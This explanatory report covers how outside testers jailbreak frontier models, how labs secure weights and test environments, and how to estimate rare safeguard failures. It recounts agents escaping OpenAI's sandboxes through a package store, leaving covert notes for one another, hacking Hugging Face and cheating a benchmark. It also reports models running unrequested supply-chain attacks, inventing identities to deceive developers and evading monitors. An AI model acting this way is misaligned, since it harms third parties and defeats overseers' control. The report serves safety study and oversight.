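AISI has the most informative public record of breaking safeguards. Its expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This was probably the same test.

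Six hours is short for a company that wants jailbreaks to take considerable time and effort, but it is much longer than such attacks used to take. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the increase at 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies leads AISI's red team, which had by then broken every system it tested.

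The increase was uneven. Davies reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. General ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks. Developers apparently get stronger safeguards by working on them rather than by making models smarter, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2.

Many criminals would take longer than AISI's testers to find a jailbreak, or would give up, because the testers are specialists and have software that can send a model thousands of automated prompts. But a universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and anyone who receives a copy can use it without repeating the work.

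AISI can also get much deeper access than the grey-box testers had. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the monitors that check conversations, and OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so the testers could attack individual parts of the system. This access lets testers find out whether a second layer would catch attacks that the first one misses.

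AISI is the best placed of the outside testers because it doesn't need OpenAI's business and has extensive access. But OpenAI decides whether to grant that access and how much, so AISI may find it awkward to publish an embarrassing result when its next test depends on OpenAI's goodwill. It did, however, report that it had completely broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

AISI's prominent results on Astra cover its capabilities and behavior rather than how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. Zero Energy measured what the model can do with its safeguards off. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model can behave badly in such a test even if its safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

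The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also worked with OpenAI. Astra went through a separate, voluntary White House review, which OpenAI says led to no requests for changes to the safeguards. On its own, this is weak evidence that the safeguards work, since reviewers might request no changes even if nobody had made a determined attempt to break them.

### Testing without an invitation

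Some testers publish comparisons of several developers' models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a collection of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and a program that combined them. FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, in five fields that included cybersecurity. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

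| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. Expert guidance produced most of the jailbreaks from half as many attacks. A tester who ran only random combinations would have found 18 weaknesses in Gemini and missed more than 200.

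If the $14,200 figure is the cost of the whole unsuccessful search, the average cost of finding a jailbreak could be lower, because the search may have been unlucky. Zero successes in 1,500 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.2%, which would put the average cost at around $4,700. Even then, finding a jailbreak would cost about 80 times as much as it does on Grok.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have had universal jailbreaks despite its clean result from FAR.AI. A Russian-language repost, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, says that AISI found some, and that they let the model find and exploit flaws in other people's code. The repost is a weak source, but its claim is easy to reconcile with FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI used known techniques and calls its standard a floor, whereas AISI's experts develop attacks for each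 system they test, so a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still fail AISI's.

FAR.AI's comparison also matters for the severity scales. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls frontier AI only as safe as its weakest model, which suggests that an attacker whom Claude refuses can go to Grok. That argument is strongest when the weaker model is nearly as capable. It applies less to Astra, because an attacker who wants an exploit that only Astra can write cannot switch to another model.

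Gray Swan, another testing company, runs a continuing public comparison of AI models called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Gemini. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. These results are for chemistry, and Astra's cyber safeguards could be stronger or weaker.

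People who find a jailbreak on their own have trouble getting a developer to act on it. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Both run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers can also submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. OpenAI says its rapid-response team investigates new findings around the clock.

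Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. But he and his co-authors say that developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has an interest in better treatment for testers, but its complaint is credible because it is better connected than most people who might happen to find a jailbreak. A shared severity scale could help with disputes over severity, since both sides would be arguing about the same four scores. It would help with the other two problems only if developers also promised to fix jailbreaks of a given severity by a deadline.

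### What the rules require

Few rules require developers to let outsiders attack their safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but they can use their own staff. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with some exceptions, such as when they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act.

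The code also covers the period after release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework with the code in mind. The framework lists independent external assessors under monitoring of models already on the market. Assessors who start then can find jailbreaks that the developer missed, but customers may find them first.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028, more than a year after Astra's release. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors sooner, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

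An audit may also differ from a jailbreak test. Without trying any jailbreaks, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI hired four red-teaming organisations, recorded their findings and followed its own grading rules. This would still be useful, because the auditor could see the hours, the names and the severity cut-off, which the public can't, and could check whether OpenAI set the cut-off before or after it saw the results.

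Neither arrangement fully separates the tester from the developer. A company that signs the EU code still appoints its own evaluators, and can favour competent ones who won't cause too much trouble. Testers who need no appointment, such as those who submit jailbreaks through a public programme, are freer to embarrass the developer but usually have only a customer's access to the system. Letting a public body choose the testers and requiring the developer to give them the access that AISI had would ease both problems, but it would also let more people handle a model that can break into computers.

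## Securing the model and the places where it is tested

The thief who wants the clinic's patient records would have a much easier time with a stolen copy of Astra's weights, because none of the protections on OpenAI's servers would apply to it. The copy would still refuse harmful requests as Astra does, but further training can remove those refusals. OpenAI also makes "helpful-only" versions of Astra, which don't refuse, so that testers can measure what the model can do. A thief who stole one of those wouldn't need the extra training.

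Theft is also permanent, because a developer can't recall a copied file the way it can repair a jailbreak within hours. It has to protect every copy of a model, and a model in development has many because engineers save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) throughout training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the family of models responsible and secured their weights. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint from that family that it had missed.

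### Theft and copying

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who try easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
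| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At level 3, a criminal gang or a bribed employee should fail to steal the weights, but a determined intelligence service might succeed. For Astra, OpenAI lists encrypted checkpoints, access controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, a programme against insider threats and alarms that should go off if someone tries to remove the weights. It doesn't say which level these protections reach or aim for. The level matters more for a Critical model, because a model that can break into hardened systems is an obvious target for the most capable attackers. A gang that already has a model like Astra could presumably attack as well as a group one level above it, so a level that seemed adequate in 2024 may not be now.

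Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training a new model on its answers. Developers ordinarily use this method, called distillation, to make a small, cheap model from a large one. But an outsider can do it without permission through a customer account, and the copy has none of the original's monitoring. Encrypting checkpoints doesn't prevent this, so a developer has to look for signs of it in how customers use the model.

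### The Hugging Face incident

Capability tests are themselves risky. To find out what a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, tell it to break into something and give it plenty of time. The isolation of the test environment is then the main thing preventing the model from reaching outside computers.

In July 2026, the isolation around OpenAI's test environment failed while the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a secret string. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller part. Neither model had the safeguards that customers' versions have.

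Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the store to get onto the internet. They also left each other notes in the store. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

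The agents were looking for answers to the test. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already obtained the secret string by cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check, so the continued attacks would not have raised their scores.

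Several controls had to fail for this to happen. The network isolation covered each sandbox but depended on a shared service with its own route to the internet. Many sandboxes also used the same login for that service, so an agent could easily read what another had left there. OpenAI monitored some models' reasoning, mainly when staff used them for coding or during its most advanced training runs, but not in every research run where a model had tools.

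The people who might have stopped it also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. OpenAI's own chronology is uncomfortable reading:

- In May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving notes for one another in the package store, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. They advised that the run did not have to stop.
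- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and it connected the two events a day later.

The missed warnings look worse than the software flaws. No company can rule out unknown flaws, but it can stop a test that has just taken over one of its own systems. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the message board was. So others at the company knew, but the information hadn't reached the leaders who needed it.

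Outsiders examined only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's response after 19 July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, but for those periods readers depend largely on the company's own account, which, to its credit, includes most of the evidence against the company.

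### Accidents elsewhere

OpenAI's agents had to get past the isolation around them, but models in other accidents that summer had less to get past. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's cyber evaluations because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had also reached the internet and hacked another party's system, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. By the middle of that month, every major AI lab had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios'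 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

AISI also had an incident, though nothing was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what an attacker could do with them. From 25 to 28 July, it made 122 runs of two of its cyber challenges and found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some targeted real people and organisations, but the technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says these attempts failed and caused no harm that AISI knows of. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept a change containing malicious code. Most of the 19 instances involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according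 to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

AISI's case is the hardest to prevent. A checklist can catch a mistaken network setting, but AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Removing the connection would make its tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. A simulated internet is a compromise, although a model may notice the simulation and behave differently.

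### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with broad restrictions. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outgoing network access for the research sandboxes and then removed the package store from them. It also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

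The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Some of the bad behavior seen in July had developed during this kind of training, so pausing testing alone would not have addressed it. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found cases in which an agent had been rewarded for cheating by going out of bounds. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and got full marks. The rate of such probing rose over at least one training run.

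During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them, and extended its monitoring. While the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved and whether the new protections worked.

OpenAI's lasting changes address the July failures fairly directly. The company now requires potentially dangerous code written by a model to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. Two independent sets of network controls surround these machines, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, so breaking a single service should no longer open a path to the internet. High-risk workloads can reach only a store of saved web content, and only for specific work. OpenAI also switched to a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout a run and does not let the model install packages, and used it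 for Astra.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to Astra, encrypting its checkpoints and restricting who can use them. Before staff could use Astra widely for coding, it had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whether in training, tests or ordinary office work.

The monitoring begins with activation classifiers, which check the model at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators that read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Making a pause the default is probably the best single change, because on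 27 June the staff who looked into the alert let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

Pausing the agents within an hour of detection would have been fast enough in July, when they took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. An hour leaves less room with newer models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's simulated company network took a little over five hours. In August, a person still had to trigger the pause. OpenAI was building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and to end a run automatically if nobody answered the alert. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

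OpenAI has less influence over outside testers, and the accidents at Anthropic and Meta happened in such testers' environments. On 7 August OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations. In a separate statement on outside tests of its models, it said it also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer practices. OpenAI could go further than recommending controls and refuse to hand over a Critical model with its safeguards off until the tester had shown that the environment was sealed. However, a developer could then use security as a reason to keep an unwelcome tester out. Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access, so strict isolation is practical for at least some outside work.

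These changes did not settle the matter, since further incidents led to OpenAI's second training pause in late September.

### How the controls are tested

Robustness testing has an equivalent for security controls, in which a tester tries to break out of the environment or steal the weights and measures how far the attempt gets. OpenAI has published one result that comes close, from Sandbox Bench, where Astra broke 10 of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1. The results differ a lot by type of component:

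| Component | Challenges | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes (programs that run other programs) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Parsers (programs that read files) | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxies that filter outgoing traffic | 3 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI uses the benchmark to decide which components to strengthen first. Based on these results, the runtimes are the obvious candidates, although five challenges are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

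But Sandbox Bench measures the model, not the finished defences. Each challenge isolates one component, whereas a real escape means getting through the component, the container around it and the virtual machine around that, then finding a way across the network. The result therefore doesn't show whether the outer defences are good or poor. *Securing AI Model Weights* and similar guidance can describe good defences, but only an attack on the whole system shows whether OpenAI has built them. The way out may also be something other than a barrier, as in July, when the agents left through a service that OpenAI had provided for their convenience.

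A public benchmark raises a similar worry. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, with 18 published scenarios, and found that leading models could reliably escape a common kind of sandbox when it was badly configured. The models also had some success on harder scenarios. These results date from March, before Sol or Astra.

OpenAI relies on continuous automated testing to check the whole arrangement. Its own models attack the boundaries of its research environments in simulated break-ins, and it is adding tripwires, which are baits that no legitimate program would touch, and probes that check whether alarms go off. Continuous testing suits this problem because a network, unlike the finished model examined in a jailbreak test, changes every week, and one careless setting can undo a previously sound boundary. A weakness is that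 the same company supplies both the attackers and the defences, so both may miss the same routes, as OpenAI's staff did with the package store.

OpenAI has published no results from this testing. The difference from its jailbreak testing is plain when the two parts of Astra's system card are side by side:

| | Jailbreak testing | Security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.5% of hostile cyber prompts refused | None for the controls in use |
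| Amount of testing | 200,000 GPU-hours in one measured part | "Continuous", with no amount |
| Outside attackers | Four private organisations | None mentioned |
| Weaknesses found | New jailbreaks, now mitigated | None mentioned |

The description of the security controls is two paragraphs long. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of the defences would help a thief more than a refusal rate helps a jailbreaker. But OpenAI could say whether an outside team had tried to steal a decoy set of weights, or how long its staff took to notice a rehearsed escape, without revealing the route. The detection time would be especially useful, since in July the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

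### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

On 1 September, OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards it used in its products at the time would have prevented the July incident. Three pieces of evidence support this. The cyber safeguards would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's products cut their tendency to attack surrounding systems by more than 99%. "Auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording OpenAI tested it on.

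This is good evidence that customers were much safer than the July test environment suggests, but weaker evidence that the agents would have been stopped. Most of the dangerous actions were flagged, but not all, and a recording can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Agents that persistent might have looked for another way, and OpenAI found that Sol was less likely than Astra to respect auto-review. A hundredfold reduction can also leave several failures when there are many runs. If half of the runs on a benchmark of 898 tasks would otherwise have gone out of bounds, four or five still would. Even that few could matter, because in July one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others.

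The claim also has little bearing on the next capability test, which will again have to run without the cyber safeguards. Monitoring can run during such a test without affecting the score. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is more useful than the first, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and improved its detection of this behaviour before making it. An escape that the monitor's designers had not seen would be a harder test.

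### Unrequested attacks in simulation

Good containment would matter less if models stayed within their instructions when nobody was holding them back. OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra does. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and built "honeypots" around them, tempting shortcuts that would require an attack on the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives Sol 48% and Astra the same zero.)

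AISI found the opposite order in September. It put a pre-release Astra through a simulated security test with the cyber classifiers off and watched for supply-chain attacks that it hadn't been asked to carry out. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

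Part of the gap may be skill, since a model must be able to finish an attack as well as willing to start one. But AISI also saw other kinds of unsanctioned activity more often from Astra than from the older models. The more likely explanation for the conflict with OpenAI's result is that the two tests gave models different opportunities to break the rules. OpenAI modelled its honeypots on the Hugging Face incident and had been training its models against the behaviour behind that incident. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to respect limits in general. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's result, published later that month, supports that caution.

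The instructions explain some of Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers can easily fix that by making the automatic answer "no". AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet.

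The main limitation AISI names is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved worse or better than it otherwise would have. AISI thinks the model might try the same thing outside a simulation, and the July incidents make that hard to dismiss. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed. It warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

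Astra shows early signs of this. It broke nearly half of the Sandbox Bench components. OpenAI also reports that it is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. So far, those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide.

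## What a passed test can show

If a team attacks a safeguard 300 times and never gets through, it can rule out a breach rate (the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run) above about 1%, but any lower rate, including zero, remains possible. At a breach rate of p, the chance of 300 failed attempts in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time.

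The upper limit for n clean attempts is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−pn) falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean attempts, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

Some common methods hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap, for example, estimates a margin of error by redrawing at random from the results a tester already has. If every attempt failed, every redraw gives a success rate of zero, so the estimated margin of error is also zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, warns about this and gives 3.6% as the correct upper limit on the success rate for one of its conditions with no successes.

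### Persistent and adaptive attackers

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of breaching the safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need 3,000 attempts without a breach to establish that the breach rate is no higher than 0.1%.

If a tester finds no breach, the chance that an attacker succeeds with the same number of attempts could still be as high as 95%. If we assume before the test that all breach rates are equally likely, the chance is about 50%, which is still poor protection. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a breach.

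These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose that the 300 attempts consist of ten techniques with thirty wordings each, and that all wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The tester then has ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

They also assume that real attacks come from the same mixture as the test attacks. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks both assumptions, because the 50th attempt depends on the first 49 and may resemble nothing in the test. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that experts are very good at finding new kinds of attack.

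Testers who imitate such an attacker get more useful results, but they cannot apply the rule of three. Automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that are likely to work. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this shows where a model fails but not how likely the failure is. A well-targeted search that finds nothing is better evidence than the same number of random attempts, though nobody can say exactly how much better.

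### Claims about cost

OpenAI expects any model like Astra to have some universal jailbreaks. It therefore can't credibly claim that nobody will ever find one, but it can defend a claim about how long finding one would take, for instance that a skilled team with better access than a customer would need at least 500 hours.

The rule of three can also be applied to hours of testing. If testers find no jailbreak in T hours, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, the average time needed to find one is probably at least T/3. Anthropic's paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its newest classifiers for weapons-related requests without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers to every question. By this rule, similar testers would probably need at least about 580 hours on average to find one. At that average, one person would need more than fourteen working weeks, but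 a hundred people working separately would need less than six hours each.

The number of hours means little without some other facts about the test:

- **Skill.** An expert's 580 hours might be several years for a beginner, or the beginner might never succeed.
- **Access.** If testers see more than a customer does, their time is a cautious estimate of an outsider's.
- **Held-out attackers.** If the developer trained the model against the same attacking program that it uses in the test, the measured cost may apply only to that program.
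- **The trend.** If attacks were still succeeding more often as the budget ran out, a somewhat larger budget would probably have done more damage. A curve that has levelled off is better news, unless it has levelled off because every weak request has already failed.

OpenAI has published something on each of these for Astra, including a chart of the model's success as attacker budgets grow, but it has not published how long each new jailbreak took to find.

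Claims about the cost of finding a jailbreak also apply only to the first person who finds it, since everyone else pays only the price of a copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what an inexperienced attacker might pay. A high asking price would itself be evidence that a jailbreak is hard to find, because sellers have little reason to charge much for something buyers could easily find themselves.

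### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Few developers can test every dangerous request 58,000 times, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) began by replacing the usual pass or fail result with the probability that a model will answer a request. A model that refuses a request in a test might still answer it once in 10,000 tries, which is more worrying than once in a billion.

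They estimated this probability for each of several hundred requests and looked at the ten highest. On a suitable scale, the highest probabilities rise along a nearly straight line as the number of requests grows, so the line can be extended to a much larger set. Once the forecast supplies a probability p for each request, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempt formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance.

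The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That share was 72% across all the combinations of sizes and models tried for this measure. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

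A tenfold error is impressively small for a forecast that extrapolates a hundred times beyond the data, but it can change whether a safeguard is acceptable. Over 1,000 attempts, a breach rate of 0.01% gives an attacker about a 10% chance of success, and a rate of 0.1% gives the 63% chance above. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any useful answer. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the earlier ones, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

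### Asking the same question again

An attacker may not need a new wording at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models, with no jailbreak. They first took one answer to each with randomness switched off, then 10,000 answers with it on:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
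|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 appeared only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B on the first attempt, but when testers repeated the requests, it complied with far fewer of those it had initially refused. A single round of testing would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

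Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. The team could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers this way.

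The method requires altering the model and reading the probabilities it assigns to each word, so OpenAI could use it on Astra but an ordinary customer couldn't. The resulting estimate is precise, but it applies only to the request as worded, because even innocent rewordings could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

### When the forecasts break down

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. A simple method is to measure each request's breach rate over 100 attempts and use that rate to calculate the chance of a breach over more attempts. But if all 100 attempts fail, the measured rate is zero, so the method predicts that the request will never succeed, however many times the attacker tries.

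Feng and colleagues instead assume that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This leaves room for low rates that the test couldn't detect. If S(n) is the share of requests that survive n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is:

S(N) = S(n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. If α is 0.3 and the safeguards still block half of the requests after 100 attempts at each, they will still block about a quarter after 1,000.

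The forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The team also used the formula in reverse to estimate an attacker's effort, measured as the number of attempts needed to get through on 95% of requests. In three examples, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

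These are good forecasts for easy targets. The team tested two older models, and 1,000 attempts broke through on 72% to 100% of the requests. A developer of a strong safeguard needs to forecast much rarer failures.

The method has done less well on data in which many requests survived all 100 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a similar forecast on such data, but it didn't match the existing results, even with an added group of requests that would never fail. Some requests failed on nearly every attempt and others very rarely, a pattern that a single beta curve couldn't reproduce. The paper sensibly makes no predictions beyond 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports that success over repeated attempts doesn't follow a fixed power law, the kind of curve that Feng and colleagues' formula produces, and that most such fits are weakened by small sets of prompts.

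Eshra and colleagues estimate a rare event's probability without assuming a particular curve. They define a source of prompts in advance, keep the prompts that produce the worst answers, generate more from the same part of the distribution, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining answers represent 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the original source. This can take as few as 200 tests. However, the team used the method on answers that were far too long or repetitive, where a tester can easily tell when one is slightly worse than another. Two flat refusals look equally good, even if the model was much closer to complying in one case.

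Forecasts therefore currently work best when failures are fairly common or when the forecaster can look inside the model. They can show that a safeguard is weaker than a short test suggested, but they are less able to show that a strong safeguard is strong enough. None of these teams tried to forecast how well a complete set of safeguards, including classifiers and account bans, would withstand determined attackers.

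### How a safety case is built

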